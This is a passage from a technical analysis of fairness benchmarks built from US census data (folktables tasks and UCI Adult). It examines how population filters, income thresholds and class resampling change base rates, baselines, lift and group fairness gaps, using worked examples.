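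The survey's size also suggests that a table of 3,236,107 people is not limited to ages 17 to 89. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 ACS 1-Year PUMS Files ReadMe* (2019) says that a one-year file covers about 1% of the US population, which was roughly 327 million in 2018. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* reports that the survey data covers about 3.2 million people. At a 1% sampling rate, the US would need more than 320 million people aged 17 to 89 to produce a table of that size from that age range alone.

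A third piece of evidence comes from *An Operational Perspective*, which used folktables data from twelve western states. In its training data, *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) has 412,056 records for ACSEmployment and 214,054 for ACSIncome, a ratio of 1.93. Ding and colleagues' national counts give 1.94. The employed are also a minority in the western data, at 46% outside the smallest racial group and 37% within it. (The paper's travel-time row is identical to its public-coverage row, so the table contains at least one mistake, but the employment row has its own base rates.)

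The survey records no employment status for anyone younger than 16. The task gives a positive label to people with the code for "civilian employed, at work" and a negative label to everyone else, so it labels the children, who have no code, "not employed".

Researchers have used tables of different sizes under the name ACSEmployment. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, list 2.3 million rows, while *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) still lists 3,236,107.

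Cruz and Hardt's employment table is 29% smaller than Ding and colleagues'. Cruz and Hardt keep only four racial groups, but this can't explain most of the difference, because their tables for the other four tasks are all within about 5% of Ding and colleagues' counts. They probably applied the age filter. However, the filter alone should leave about 2.6 million people, and the race restriction probably removes only about another 100,000, so part of the difference has no obvious explanation.

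### How the filter changes the employment task

In the unfiltered table, 45.5% of people are employed, so "not employed" is the more common label by 290,663 people. The age filter removes more than twice that many people without jobs, which makes "employed" the more common label.

The base rate after the filter is less certain. It is 56.7% if, as seems likely, Ding and colleagues calculated their baseline on filtered data, or 64% if Cruz and Hardt's 2.3 million rows still include every employed person. Both rates are above 50%, so the constant predictor changes from "no for everyone" to "yes for everyone" in either case.

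Filtering by age removes a fifth of the people but raises the baseline accuracy only from 54.5% to perhaps 56.7%, so the base rate is a better sign of whether the data was filtered. A paper that reports about 45% employed in the national data almost certainly used the unfiltered table, and one that reports 57% or more almost certainly used a filtered one.

The filter also removes easy cases. It drops about 639,000 people, nearly all without jobs, who make up about 36% of everyone with a negative label. XGBoost's AUC of 0.91 on this task probably comes from unfiltered data, given the number of training records. If XGBoost scores every child below every employed person, then 36% of the comparisons behind that AUC are automatically correct. Excluding them gives an AUC of about 0.86 for the remaining people.

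Under the normal approximation, an AUC of 0.91 corresponds to an accuracy of about 83% in the unfiltered table. Removing 639,000 correct predictions lowers this estimate to about 79%.

| | All ages | Ages 17 to 89 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,236,107 | about 2.6 million |
| Employed | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Majority-class baseline | 54.5% | 56.7% |
| AUC | 0.91 | about 0.86 |
| Accuracy | about 83% | about 79% |
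| Lift (points) | about 28 | about 22 |
| Errors removed | about 63% | about 51% |

The right-hand column is an estimate. Children's scores probably form a separate cluster near zero, which a normal distribution describes badly. But Ding and colleagues' boosted trees reached 78.5% accuracy, a lift of 21.8 points. This result is close to the estimate, which is further evidence that they trained on filtered data. A model that gets 83% on the released task isn't necessarily better than theirs.

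### Leaving out the age column is not enough

Removing age from the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem here, because several other features also identify children. The military-service column is blank for everyone under 17, the cognitive-difficulty column for everyone under 5, and the schooling column for everyone under 3. Another column records whether a child's parents work.

Corrada-Emmanuel withheld age, sex and race from four small neural networks trained on the unfiltered task. One network used only military service, whether a person was born in the United States, and difficulty seeing. It could still identify everyone younger than 17 because their entry in the military column was blank.

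In the unfiltered table, a rule that predicts "not employed" where the military column is blank and "employed" everywhere else would be right for about 65% of people, nearly 11 points above the baseline. After the age filter, no one has a blank in that column, so the rule predicts "employed" for everyone and its accuracy equals the baseline.

### Children also change the fairness gaps

Including children in a dataset can shrink a fairness gap even if the model's predictions for adults stay the same. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 30% of jobless adults in group A and 20% in group B have jobs, so the false positive rates differ by 10 points. Suppose the dataset also includes children, who make up 36% of the people without jobs in each group, and the model never predicts that a child has a job. The rates then fall to 19.2% and 12.8%, and the gap shrinks to 6.4 points.

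Children can also create a gap. Suppose the false positive rate among adults is 30% in both groups and the model never predicts that a child has a job, but children are 45% of the people without jobs in group A and 30% in group B. The false positive rates for the whole groups are then 16.5% and 21%. The gap of 4.5 percentage points comes entirely from the groups' different shares of children.

The equal opportunity gap is the same in both examples because it compares only people who have jobs, and none of the children do. An intervention can therefore appear closer to satisfying equalized odds on the unfiltered task than on the filtered one, even though its equal opportunity gap is the same on both.

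## Filtering by income or employment status

Income and employment are outcomes that differ between groups, so a filter on either one keeps a different share of each group. Like an age filter, it changes the base rate and removes easy cases. It can also shrink, widen or reverse the group gap that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Selecting on an outcome

In a hypothetical population, 80% of men and 65% of women work. Among workers, 45% of men and 30% of women earn more than $50,000, and nobody without a job does. The base-rate gap between men and women is therefore 15 points among workers. Among all adults, 0.80 × 45% = 36% of men and 0.65 × 30% = 19.5% of women earn more than $50,000, so the gap is 16.5 points.

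Let w be the share of a group that works and r the share of its workers who earn above the line. The gap among all adults then has two parts:

w₁r₁ − w₂r₂ = w₂(r₁ − r₂) + r₁(w₁ − w₂)

The first part comes from pay and equals 0.65 × 15, or 9.75 points. It is smaller than the gap among workers because women without jobs have no pay to compare. The second part comes from employment and equals 0.45 × 15, or 6.75 points. Keeping only workers removes the employment part and raises the pay part to 15 points, and with these figures the two changes almost cancel.

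They cancel exactly if 70% of women work. Keeping only workers shrinks the gap if fewer women work and widens it if more do. The effects are much larger with other figures.

| Men / women who work | Workers above the line, men / women | Gap among all adults (points) | Gap among workers (points) | Effect of keeping only workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 65% | 45% / 30% | 16.5 | 15 | Shrinks it slightly |
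| 80% / 40% | 45% / 30% | 24 | 15 | Shrinks it |
| 80% / 80% | 45% / 30% | 12 | 15 | Widens it |
| 80% / 65% | 45% / 45% | 6.75 | 0 | Hides it |
| 60% / 80% | 40% / 30% | 0 | 10 | Creates it |
| 80% / 40% | 40% / 45% | 14 | −5 | Reverses it |

The last row could describe a place where childcare costs more than a low-paid job brings in. Few women work there, but those who do are well paid, so women are ahead on pay in a table that includes only workers.

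Ratios can move in the opposite direction from differences. If 75% of women worked and the other figures stayed as in the first row, keeping only workers would widen the gap from 13.5 to 15 points, but men would be 1.5 times as likely as women to earn above the line, down from 1.6 times.

The filter also affects what a fairness criterion requires of a model. Suppose a model satisfies demographic parity among workers by predicting a high income for 37.5% of each sex, and predicts a low income for everyone without a job. Among all adults in the first row, it predicts a high income for 30% of men and 24.4% of women, a demographic parity gap of 5.6 points.

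### Income data with and without a work filter

UCI Adult and ACSIncome both keep only people with some working hours and an income above $100. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) has no such restriction and includes children and people without jobs. It contains 299,285 records from the 1994 and 1995 Current Population Surveys, the same series that UCI Adult came from, and uses the same $50,000 threshold.

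The class ratios in the next table come from Le Quy and colleagues, who first dropped incomplete records from UCI Adult and the columns with the most missing values from the KDD data. They also give the KDD rates for men and women. The UCI Adult rates for men and women follow from the group sizes in *TABFAIRGDT*, a paper on synthetic data by Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025).

| | UCI Adult | KDD Census-Income |
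|---|---|---|
| Records after cleaning | 45,222 | 284,556 |
| Youngest person | 17 | under 1 |
| Ratio of yes to no | 1 : 3.03 | 1 : 15.30 |
| Base rate | 24.8% | 6.1% |
| Majority-class baseline | 75.2% | 93.9% |
| Men above $50,000 | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| Women above $50,000 | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| Group base-rate gap (points) | 19.9 | 7.5 |
| Men's rate divided by women's | 2.8 | 4.0 |

On the KDD data, even a perfect model has a lift of only 6.1 points, a quarter of the maximum on UCI Adult. The gap between men and women is much smaller in points than on UCI Adult, but larger as a ratio.

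This difference also affects the measured effect of fairness interventions. Panagiotou and colleagues trained boosted trees on both datasets, using a smaller set of about 95,000 KDD records. Models trained on the original data had an AUC of 0.93 on UCI Adult and 0.95 on the KDD data, but the demographic parity gap was 17.8 points on UCI Adult and only 4.6 on the KDD data. They then trained the same kind of model on synthetic data generated by their method to have a weaker link between sex and income. The gap fell by 10.0 points on UCI Adult and 2.6 points on the KDD data. The reduction in points was almost four times as large on UCI Adult, but the method removed about 56% of the gap on both datasets.

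### How much of the difference comes from the filter?

UCI Adult defines income as adjusted gross income, a figure from tax returns, while the KDD data use each person's total income. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that the two labels may therefore behave differently.

A rough calculation suggests that the definition matters more than the filter. The KDD data have about 150,000 records for each year, roughly three times as many as UCI Adult's 48,842. If UCI Adult's filter had removed only people below the $50,000 line, the base rate would have roughly tripled, from 6.1% to about 19%, but it is actually nearly 25%.

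The excess is all among men. UCI Adult has about 46% as many men as one year of the KDD data and 21% as many women. Removing only people below the line would raise the men's rate from 10% to about 22% and the women's from 2.5% to about 12%. The women's rate in UCI Adult is close to 12%, but the men's is 31%. By these figures, the filter alone would widen the gap from 7.5 points to about 10, and something else accounts for the remaining 10 points or so of the gap in UCI Adult.

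A likely explanation is that married couples who file jointly report a single adjusted gross income. If the survey usually entered it on the husband's record, some men would be above $50,000 only because of their wives' earnings. Many working wives would have no recorded income, and the filter would drop them. This would also explain why women make up only 33% of UCI Adult, although they were nearly half of American workers in 1994.

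ACSIncome filters and labels records by total personal income, so it copies UCI Adult's rule but defines income differently. Women make up 46% of the records in Panagiotou and colleagues' ACSIncome data for Utah.

The work filter lowers ACSIncome's baseline substantially. About 37% of the 1,664,500 people in the national table earn more than $50,000, so the baseline is 63.1%. If nobody outside the table had an income that high, the whole survey would have a base rate of 19% and a baseline of 81%. Under the same assumption, keeping everyone older than 16 would give a baseline of about 76%. The true baselines without the work filter must be somewhat lower, because some retired people have pensions or investment income above $50,000.

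### ACSPublicCoverage and eligibility

Nearly all Americans qualify for Medicare at 65, whatever their income. Most younger people with public insurance have Medicaid, a program for people on low incomes. ACSPublicCoverage therefore keeps only people younger than 65 with an income below $30,000, a group that includes many people with public insurance and many without it.

In 2018, 35.6% of the whole population had public coverage, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Percentage of People With Public Health Insurance Up in 11 States* (2019). The base rate in the filtered task is 29.8%. The filter selects people on low incomes but still lowers the share with public insurance, because excluding people aged 65 and over has a larger effect than the income limit. That age group was about 16% of the population, and if 95% of them had public coverage, the rate among everyone younger was about 24%.

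| People kept | Base rate | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Younger than 65 (estimate) | about 24% | about 76% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 29.8% | 70.2% |

The comparison is approximate, because the Census Bureau weights its figures, while Ding and colleagues used unweighted records.

The age limit removes an easy prediction. Without a filter, a rule that predicts public coverage only for people aged 65 and over would be right for about 79% of people. This matches the accuracy of boosted trees on the filtered task, even though the rule contains no information about who gets Medicaid.

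The filter also removes children under 15, which its description does not mention. The survey records personal income only for people aged 15 and over. In the package's code, a comparison between a missing income and $30,000 is false, so younger children fail the income test. A 2022 copy of the task on OpenML, a public dataset archive, is consistent with this. The copy, *ACSPublicCoverage*, has the same 1,138,289 rows as the original and exactly 50 different ages, which fits a range of 15 to 64. Its cognitive-difficulty column contains only the values for yes and no, whereas the survey leaves that column blank for children under 5. Medicaid and a related program cover a large share of American children, and the task leaves out nearly all of them.

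Even for adults, the $30,000 limit matches eligibility only loosely. It applies to a person's own income, while Medicaid eligibility depends mostly on household income and size. In states that had expanded Medicaid, an adult living alone qualified in 2018 with an income of up to about $16,750, and a family of four with up to about $34,600. The filter keeps a single person with an income of $25,000, which is too high to qualify, and a person with no income whose spouse is wealthy. It drops a parent who supports a family of four on $33,000 and qualifies. The features don't include household income or household size, so a model can only estimate them from features such as marital status.

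Besides Medicaid, the label counts Medicare, which some people get before 65 because of a disability, and health programs for veterans and their families.

Selecting on income can hide a gap in insurance coverage, just as selecting on work can hide a gap in pay. Suppose that in both groups, 30% of people with low incomes and 5% of everyone else have public coverage, and that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have low incomes. Across the whole population, 20% of group A and 15% of group B have public coverage, but among people with low incomes, the rate is 30% in both groups.

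The filter can also magnify a difference between states. In 2018, 37.4% of people had public coverage in states that had expanded Medicaid and 32.8% in the others, a difference of 4.6 points. ACSPublicCoverage keeps about 35% of the survey's records. If the entire difference came from people the filter keeps, it would be about 13 points (4.6/0.35) in the filtered data. The states differ in other ways too, so the actual difference could be well below or above that.

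### ACSTravelTime and people who work at home

People without jobs have no commute, so ACSTravelTime leaves them out. It keeps only people with the employment code that ACSEmployment labels positive. Corrada-Emmanuel counted 1,472,722 people with that code, and ACSTravelTime has 1,466,648. The other 6,074 are probably 16-year-olds, whom the task's age limit excludes.

ACSIncome defines workers differently, by their usual hours over the past 12 months, so it includes people who have since lost their jobs or retired. It also drops some people who are working, such as the owner of a business that made a loss. Results on the two tasks therefore come from different sets of workers.

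People who work at home have a job but no commute, so the survey leaves their travel time blank. *How Long Is the Journey to Work?* (Oyelaran and Whitcombe, 2026) reports that they were 5.3% of US workers in 2018, which would be about 78,000 of the records with the employment code. ACSTravelTime has only 6,074 fewer records than the full count, so its filter cannot have removed them.

People who work at home have a blank travel time, so their label depends on how the code treats a blank. A folktables task creates its label by applying a comparison to one column of the survey. *Auditing Bias*, a tutorial that uses the package, shows this for employment, where the code tests whether the status code equals 1. For travel time, the test is whether the commute is longer than 20 minutes, and Ding and colleagues specify a label of 0 otherwise. In Python, a missing value is never greater than a number,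 so people who work at home get the same label as people with a commute of 20 minutes or less.

This partly explains why the baseline is 56.3%, even though one would expect a threshold at the national median to split the labels evenly.

The other reason is that many people probably report a commute of exactly 20 minutes. At most half of people can be above a median, and anyone at exactly 20 minutes gets the negative label. Survey respondents seem to round their answers. In 2024, 13.7% of commuters reported 30 to 34 minutes, compared with 7.0% for 25 to 29 minutes and 3.4% for 35 to 39. Oyelaran and Whitcombe consider this spike consistent with people rounding to half an hour.

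The published figures allow a rough estimate of each effect. The task's base rate is 43.7%. If 5.3% of the people in it work at home, then 46.1% of those who commute (43.7/0.947) travel for more than 20 minutes, and the baseline among commuters would be 53.9% rather than 56.3%. People who work at home therefore account for about 2.4 of the 6.3 points by which the baseline exceeds an even split, and answers of exactly 20 minutes account for most of the other 3.9.

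A model can easily identify people who work at home, because "worked at home" is a value of the means-of-transportation feature. Identifying them adds nothing to the model's lift, since a constant prediction of "no" is also right for all of them. Excluding them would raise the boosted trees' lift from 8.7 points to about 9.2.

The problem is larger in more recent data. The share of people working at home was 17.9% in 2021 and 13.3% in 2024. If 46.1% of commuters still traveled more than 20 minutes, the baseline would be 62% in 2021 and 60% in 2024. A researcher using data from those years could mistake a rise in home working for a fall in commuting times.

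Home working can also create a gap in base rates between groups whose commuters are equally likely to travel for more than 20 minutes. If 46% of commuters in each group do so, but 20% of workers in one group and 5% in the other work at home, the base rates are 36.8% and 43.7%, a gap of 6.9 points.

Other users of the survey handle home workers in different ways. The official average travel time leaves them out. *Commuting to work and gender-conforming social norms* (2022), a study of couples, gives them a commute of zero minutes and states this in its list of variables. With a 20-minute threshold, a commute of zero produces the same labels as the folktables code. Using zero suits studies of how much time people lose to travel, but leaving home workers out is better for studies of how far workplaces are from homes.

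### When to keep only workers

Keeping only workers is right when the decision concerns only workers, as when an employer audits the pay of its own employees. The filter is also right when the label makes no sense for anyone else, as with commuting time. But people without jobs still have an income, even if it is zero, so the label does not require ACSIncome to exclude them.

That choice hides part of the disparity when a decision also affects people without jobs. For example, a bank might use predicted income to decide which adults receive a credit card offer. Among workers in the first invented population above, men are 1.5 times as likely as women to have a high income, but the ratio rises to 1.85 among the adults the bank might contact.

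Filtering by employment status is most misleading when access to work may itself be unfair. If employers reject qualified women, those women are missing from the table. The women who remain may also differ from the men in ways that the features don't record. For example, if employers hire only the most able women but a wider range of men, the women in the table will be more able on average than men of the same age and schooling. Equal pay would then suggest unequal treatment, but a benchmark limited to workers would show no gap.

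Ding and colleagues present their data as a way to test and compare fairness methods, and leave the study of inequality in income or employment to social scientists. A benchmark used this way doesn't have to match a real decision exactly, but its filter still determines how large a gap each method has to close and how much accuracy it can lose. A method's results on a table of workers are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a table of all adults.

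## Moving the label threshold instead of the filter

A researcher can change the base rate by filtering the population, moving the label threshold, or resampling the classes. Filtering removes a particular kind of person. Moving the threshold keeps everyone but changes what the label means. Resampling leaves the label's definition alone and discards or copies records at random, at a different rate for each class. Each method can raise a base rate from 24% to 50%, but the resulting prediction tasks are different.

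| | Filter the people | Move the threshold | Resample the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of people in the table | Changes | Stays the same | Changes between labels, but not within a label |
| Question | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Chance of "yes" for given features | Stays the same if the filter uses only features | Changes | Odds change by one constant factor |
| ROC curve of a fixed model | Usually changes | Usually changes | Stays the same in expectation |
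| Population in the table | A narrower real one | The original one | No real one |

The ROC curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the score cut-off moves. Each rate is calculated within a single label, so discarding a random half of the people labeled "no" changes the base rate but leaves the curve the same on average. A filter usually also changes the mix of people within each label, which can shift the curve. A new label threshold does the same by moving people from one label to the other. Lowering an income threshold from $50,000 to $25,000, for example, adds everyone who earns between the two amounts to the positives, and they may be harder or easier to recognize than the people already there.

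The invented table of 200 people from the first section shows the effect of resampling. It has 60 people labeled "yes" and 140 labeled "no". Keeping a random 60 of the 140 gives these averages for the same model:

| | Original table | After resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| Lift (points) | 10.5 | 28.5 |
| Errors removed | 35% | 57% |
| Group base-rate gap (points) | 20 | 24 |
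| Demographic parity gap (points) | 23 | 23.3 |
| Equal opportunity gap (points) | 5 | 5 |
| Equalized odds gap (points) | 15 | 15 |

Lift nearly triples even though the model makes the same prediction for every person who remains. A model trained on the resampled table would predict "yes" for many people whose true label is probably "no", because its usual cut-off of 50% corresponds to a 30% chance in the original table.

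### Why $50,000 was a high line in 1994

UCI Adult records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, so its users can't move the threshold. Ding and colleagues could move it because their reconstruction includes each person's income in dollars.

"Retiring Adult" reports a median income of $26,000 in 1994. The $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Only about one in eight Black people and one in nine women had incomes above it, so a model can be accurate on both groups by predicting that everyone is below it.

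Ding and colleagues describe these as percentiles of US income, but the percentiles almost certainly cover only the people the filter keeps. UCI Adult's base rate is 23.9%, which matches the 76th percentile. In the unfiltered KDD census data, about 94% of people were below $50,000.

The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) also calls the threshold very high and warns that some results on UCI Adult may be artifacts of it.

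### The threshold experiment

Ding and colleagues tested this by building a series of tasks from the reconstruction, with the same people and features but thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. For each threshold, they trained boosted trees and measured accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap between men and women. All three varied substantially with the threshold.

They then applied three interventions to achieve demographic parity. Two were Learning Fair Representations and post-processing, which they also compared on ACSIncome. The third, the reductions method, turns the fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems with different weights on the records, and combines the resulting models.

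Enforcing parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. Studies that used only the standard UCI Adult label therefore tested these methods where parity reduced accuracy relatively little.

The threshold also changed the trade-off between fairness criteria. When the reductions method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap rose steadily with the threshold. At high thresholds, the confidence intervals around that gap were too wide to rank the methods.

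A rough calculation shows why the first two patterns might occur. It assumes incomes, on a suitable scale, follow normal distributions with the same spread for men and women. In UCI Adult, 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women have incomes above $50,000, which puts the two averages about 0.72 standard deviations apart. Suppose a model predicts every label correctly, and a researcher then makes it select men and women at the same rate without changing the total number selected.

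| Threshold | Men above | Women above | Base-rate gap (points) | Men's rate divided by women's | Accuracy lost (points) | Equal opportunity gap afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 59% | 31% | 28 | 1.9 | 12 | 15 |
| $50,000 | 31% | 11% | 20 | 2.8 | 9 | 21 |
| Top 5% of incomes | 7% | 1% | 5 | 5.0 | 2 | 26 |

Enforcing parity reduces accuracy the most near the median, where the base-rate gap is widest and the researcher has to change the most predictions. The equal opportunity gap grows with the threshold because it depends on the ratio of the groups' base rates. The adjusted model still identifies every woman above the threshold, but it misses a growing share of the men above it. A real model would usually lose less accuracy because the researcher could change its least certain predictions.

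Ding and colleagues chose the settings for Learning Fair Representations by a search at $50,000, so the method may look worse at other thresholds partly because it wasn't tuned for them. They also used only five trees, after finding that this slightly beat the default model at $50,000. But tuning Learning Fair Representations can't explain the whole result, because the loss of accuracy again varied substantially when they repeated the experiment with equal opportunity as the goal, using only the reductions method and post-processing.

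The training and test sets contain 32,094 and 13,755 people, together 3,682 fewer than the full reconstruction. Dropping incomplete records from UCI Adult removes a similar number, 3,620, so Ding and colleagues probably dropped incomplete records here too. If so, the threshold experiment also includes a small, unstated population filter.

### How a fixed dollar line ages

ACSIncome keeps UCI Adult's $50,000 threshold, but consumer prices rose by about 70% between 1994 and 2018. By 2018 the threshold was therefore worth roughly $29,000 in 1994 dollars, which is much closer to the 1994 median than to $50,000. The share of people above the threshold rose from about 24% in the 1994 data to about 37% in the 2018 data.

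The next table adds lift and true positive rates to the accuracies given earlier for Ding and colleagues' boosted trees.

| | 1994 reconstruction | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| Majority-class baseline | about 76% | about 63% |
| Lift (points) | about 10 | about 18 |
| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
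| Equal opportunity gap (points) | 11.5 | 14.8 |

Accuracy is 5.6 points lower on the newer task, but lift is more than 7 points higher. The 2018 baseline is approximate because it comes from the full ACSIncome table, while this comparison used slightly fewer people. Lift is also much higher in Ding and colleagues' other national results for boosted trees on ACSIncome than on the 1994 data.

"Retiring Adult" uses the wider equal opportunity gap to argue that larger datasets and social progress don't necessarily reduce disparities. The comparison is weak evidence about social progress, because the threshold was at the 76th percentile in one year and about the 63rd in the other. The paper's own experiment shows that moving the threshold changes the gap even when the people stay the same. The ratio of the two true positive rates hardly changed, from 0.80 to 0.78.

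The 1994 gap is also imprecise. UCI Adult includes about 4,700 Black people, so a test set with 30% of the data would contain fewer than 200 who earned more than $50,000. Sampling error alone could easily produce a 3.3-point difference between the two gaps. A fairer comparison would set the 2018 threshold at that year's 76th percentile, which folktables allows.

A fixed income threshold can also become outdated between training and testing. Ding and colleagues trained models on the 2014 ACSIncome data and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant. Rising pay is one possible cause of the fall, since it moves people with the same job and schooling across the threshold. The experiment doesn't separate this from other changes in those years.

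### Where the line is now

The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule* (2025) lists December 4, 2025 as the release date for the 2024 one-year microdata, the kind of file ACSIncome is built from. The Bureau's *Census Bureau Embargo for the 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2026) set the release of the 2025 summary tables for October 29, 2026.

Anyone with the microdata can apply the ACSIncome filter and calculate the share of people with incomes above $50,000. Based on other published figures, that share now appears to be close to half, although it depends heavily on who counts as a worker.

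The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Increases* covers everyone who earned any wages. DQYDJ (2024), a personal finance site, uses the Current Population Survey to calculate total income for people who worked or wanted to. ArcticStat (2026) reproduces the 2024 ACS earnings table for Alaska. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) gives median pay for full-time employees as $1,232 a week, or about $64,000 a year.

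| People covered | Period | Median | Share above $50,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with wages | 2022 | $40,847 | about 42% (interpolated) | Social Security Administration |
| People who worked or wanted to | 2023 | $50,200 | about half | DQYDJ |
| Alaskans with earnings | 2024 | $50,872 | about half | ArcticStat |
| Alaskans working full-time all year | 2024 | $66,828 | about 69% | ArcticStat |
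| Full-time employees | Third quarter of 2026 | about $64,000 | more than half | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

DQYDJ's definition is the closest to ACSIncome's, because both use total income and include part-time workers. The wage figures give a lower limit, since they leave out other income and are older. In the latest ACS data, an estimated 45% to 50% of people in the ACSIncome population earn more than $50,000, which gives a baseline between 50% and 55%. The share could also be slightly above half, but the baseline would still be in that range.

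If boosted trees still remove 48% of the baseline's errors, as they did in 2018, their accuracy would now be about 74% to 77%. That would be roughly 10 points below the 1994 result, but the lift over the baseline would be more than twice as large. A reader who compared only the raw accuracies would conclude that models had become much worse at predicting income.

A work filter can now change which label is more common. Among Alaskans who work full-time all year, predicting that everyone earns more than $50,000 would be right about 69% of the time. The $50,000 threshold also now falls between the median earnings of men ($53,979) and women ($44,484) in Alaska, so most men with earnings were above it and most women with earnings were below it.

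A fixed $50,000 threshold keeps moving down the pay scale as long as pay rises, even if prices rise faster. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, median full-time pay rose by 1.5% while consumer prices rose by 3.5%. The threshold moved further down the pay scale even though the typical worker could buy less.

A quick check on a newer ACS release can use the table of earnings by sex described in Census Reporter's *Table B20001*, which has a bracket starting at $50,000. Adding up the brackets from there gives a national share, but not exactly the ACSIncome base rate, because the table counts only earnings, not other income, and includes 16-year-olds. It also puts people who earn exactly $50,000 in the upper bracket, while ACSIncome labels them "no". This last difference may be noticeable because people tend to report round numbers.

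### A median line or a policy line?

Setting the threshold at the median gives a baseline of about 50%, which leaves the most room for a model to improve on it. The classes also stay balanced as pay rises, provided the researcher recalculates the median each year. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymizing data affects fairness, uses the median by default for both the UCI Adult reconstruction and ACSIncome, then varies the threshold to see whether its results change.

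But a median depends on the filter and the place. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), a paper on documenting data preparation, used folktables to build income tasks from the 2015 survey. With the default filter, median income was $36,000 in California, $45,000 in Connecticut and $31,100 in Utah. If each state's median were the threshold, someone earning $40,000 would be labeled "yes" in California and Utah but "no" in Connecticut. The three tasks would be equally balanced, but each would predict whether income exceeds a different amount.

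Tasks with the same income threshold aren't comparable if their filters differ. *Smallset Timelines* built a second California task with the same $36,000 threshold but a different filter. The share of women above the threshold was 43.8% with the default filter and 29.4% with the other. A paper that reports only "income above $36,000" leaves out the filter, which changed women's base rate here by more than 14 points.

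The larger objection to a median threshold is that few real decisions use one. A lender or a benefits office sets its threshold based on costs or the law, and may select 5% of people or 80%. The threshold experiment shows that a method that works well on a balanced task may perform differently at such rates.

A policy threshold isn't always one obvious number either. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) studied models that choose which US tax returns to audit. The label was whether an audit would find a significant error in the tax owed, so the researchers had to set a dollar threshold for "significant". Raising it from $200 to $1,000 barely changed how a random forest, another tree-based model, distributed audits across incomes. At $5,000, the model focused even more on people with low incomes. At $10,000, it shifted almost entirely to people with high incomes, but a very high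 share of its audits found nothing to correct.

The random forest also recovered more tax with the $1,000 label ($4.92 billion) than with the $200 label ($3.05 billion), even though the distribution of audits across incomes was similar. Researchers can judge these thresholds by their consequences, such as revenue and wasted audits. Users of the income benchmarks can't show that $50,000 is better than $40,000 this way, because those benchmarks have no such consequences to measure.

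For comparing methods, a threshold at the median is the better default, because it makes differences easier to see and isn't meant to represent a particular decision. For a claim about lending, benefits or audits, the threshold should come from that decision, even if the classes are badly unbalanced. Resampling the classes for the test would make the accuracy figures look more informative, but the test set would no longer have the same mix of people as the lender or agency has to decide about.

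## Group base rates and the constant predictor

Each group in a benchmark has its own base rate, and therefore its own majority-class baseline. If b_g is the base rate in group g, the group baseline is max(b_g, 1 − b_g). The group lift is A_g, the model's accuracy on that group, minus the group baseline.

In the invented table of 200 people, a constant predictor that says "no" for everyone is right for 60% of group A and 80% of group B. The model is right for 75% of group A and 86% of group B, so it improves on the constant predictor by 15 points in group A but only 6 in group B, even though its accuracy is higher in group B.

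UCI Adult shows the same pattern. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women. They call this atypical, because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, and attribute it to the high $50,000 threshold.

| Group | Accuracy | Group baseline | Lift (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 76% | 9.0 | 38% |
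| Black people | 91.4% | 88% | 3.4 | 28% |
| Women | 92.7% | 89% | 3.7 | 34% |
| Men (estimate) | about 81% | about 69% | about 12 | about 40% |

The estimate for men is calculated from the other figures and women's share of the dataset, which is about a third. Accuracy is highest for Black people and women, but these groups have the least lift. The share of errors removed, which accounts for their higher baselines, is also lower for them, but the gap is much smaller than it is for lift.

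When every group has the same majority label, the overall lift is the average of the group lifts, weighted by group size. When the groups have different majority labels, a model can get overall lift just by telling the groups apart. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women earn more than $50,000. A rule that predicts "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman is right 55% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Its lift is zero within each group, and its demographic parity gap is 100 points. Income benchmarks built from recent data could have this problem, since the $50,000 threshold now falls between men's and women's median earnings in at least one state, Alaska.

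### The limit that a base-rate gap sets on parity

Suppose a model satisfies demographic parity by predicting "yes" for a share q of each group. In a group with base rate b, at least |q − b| of the people must get a wrong prediction. If q is larger than b, there aren't enough true positives to fill the places, and if q is smaller, some true positives miss out. Adding the two groups' error rates gives:

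Err_A + Err_B ≥ |q − b_A| + |q − b_B| ≥ |b_A − b_B|

The second step holds because no value of q can be close to both base rates if they are far apart. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half that gap. This applies to every model, however good its features. If the model only approximates parity, the lower limit on the sum of the error rates falls by the size of the demographic parity gap.

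One copy of UCI Adult has base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. For any model that satisfies demographic parity on this data, the error rates for men and women add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, the difference between the two base rates.

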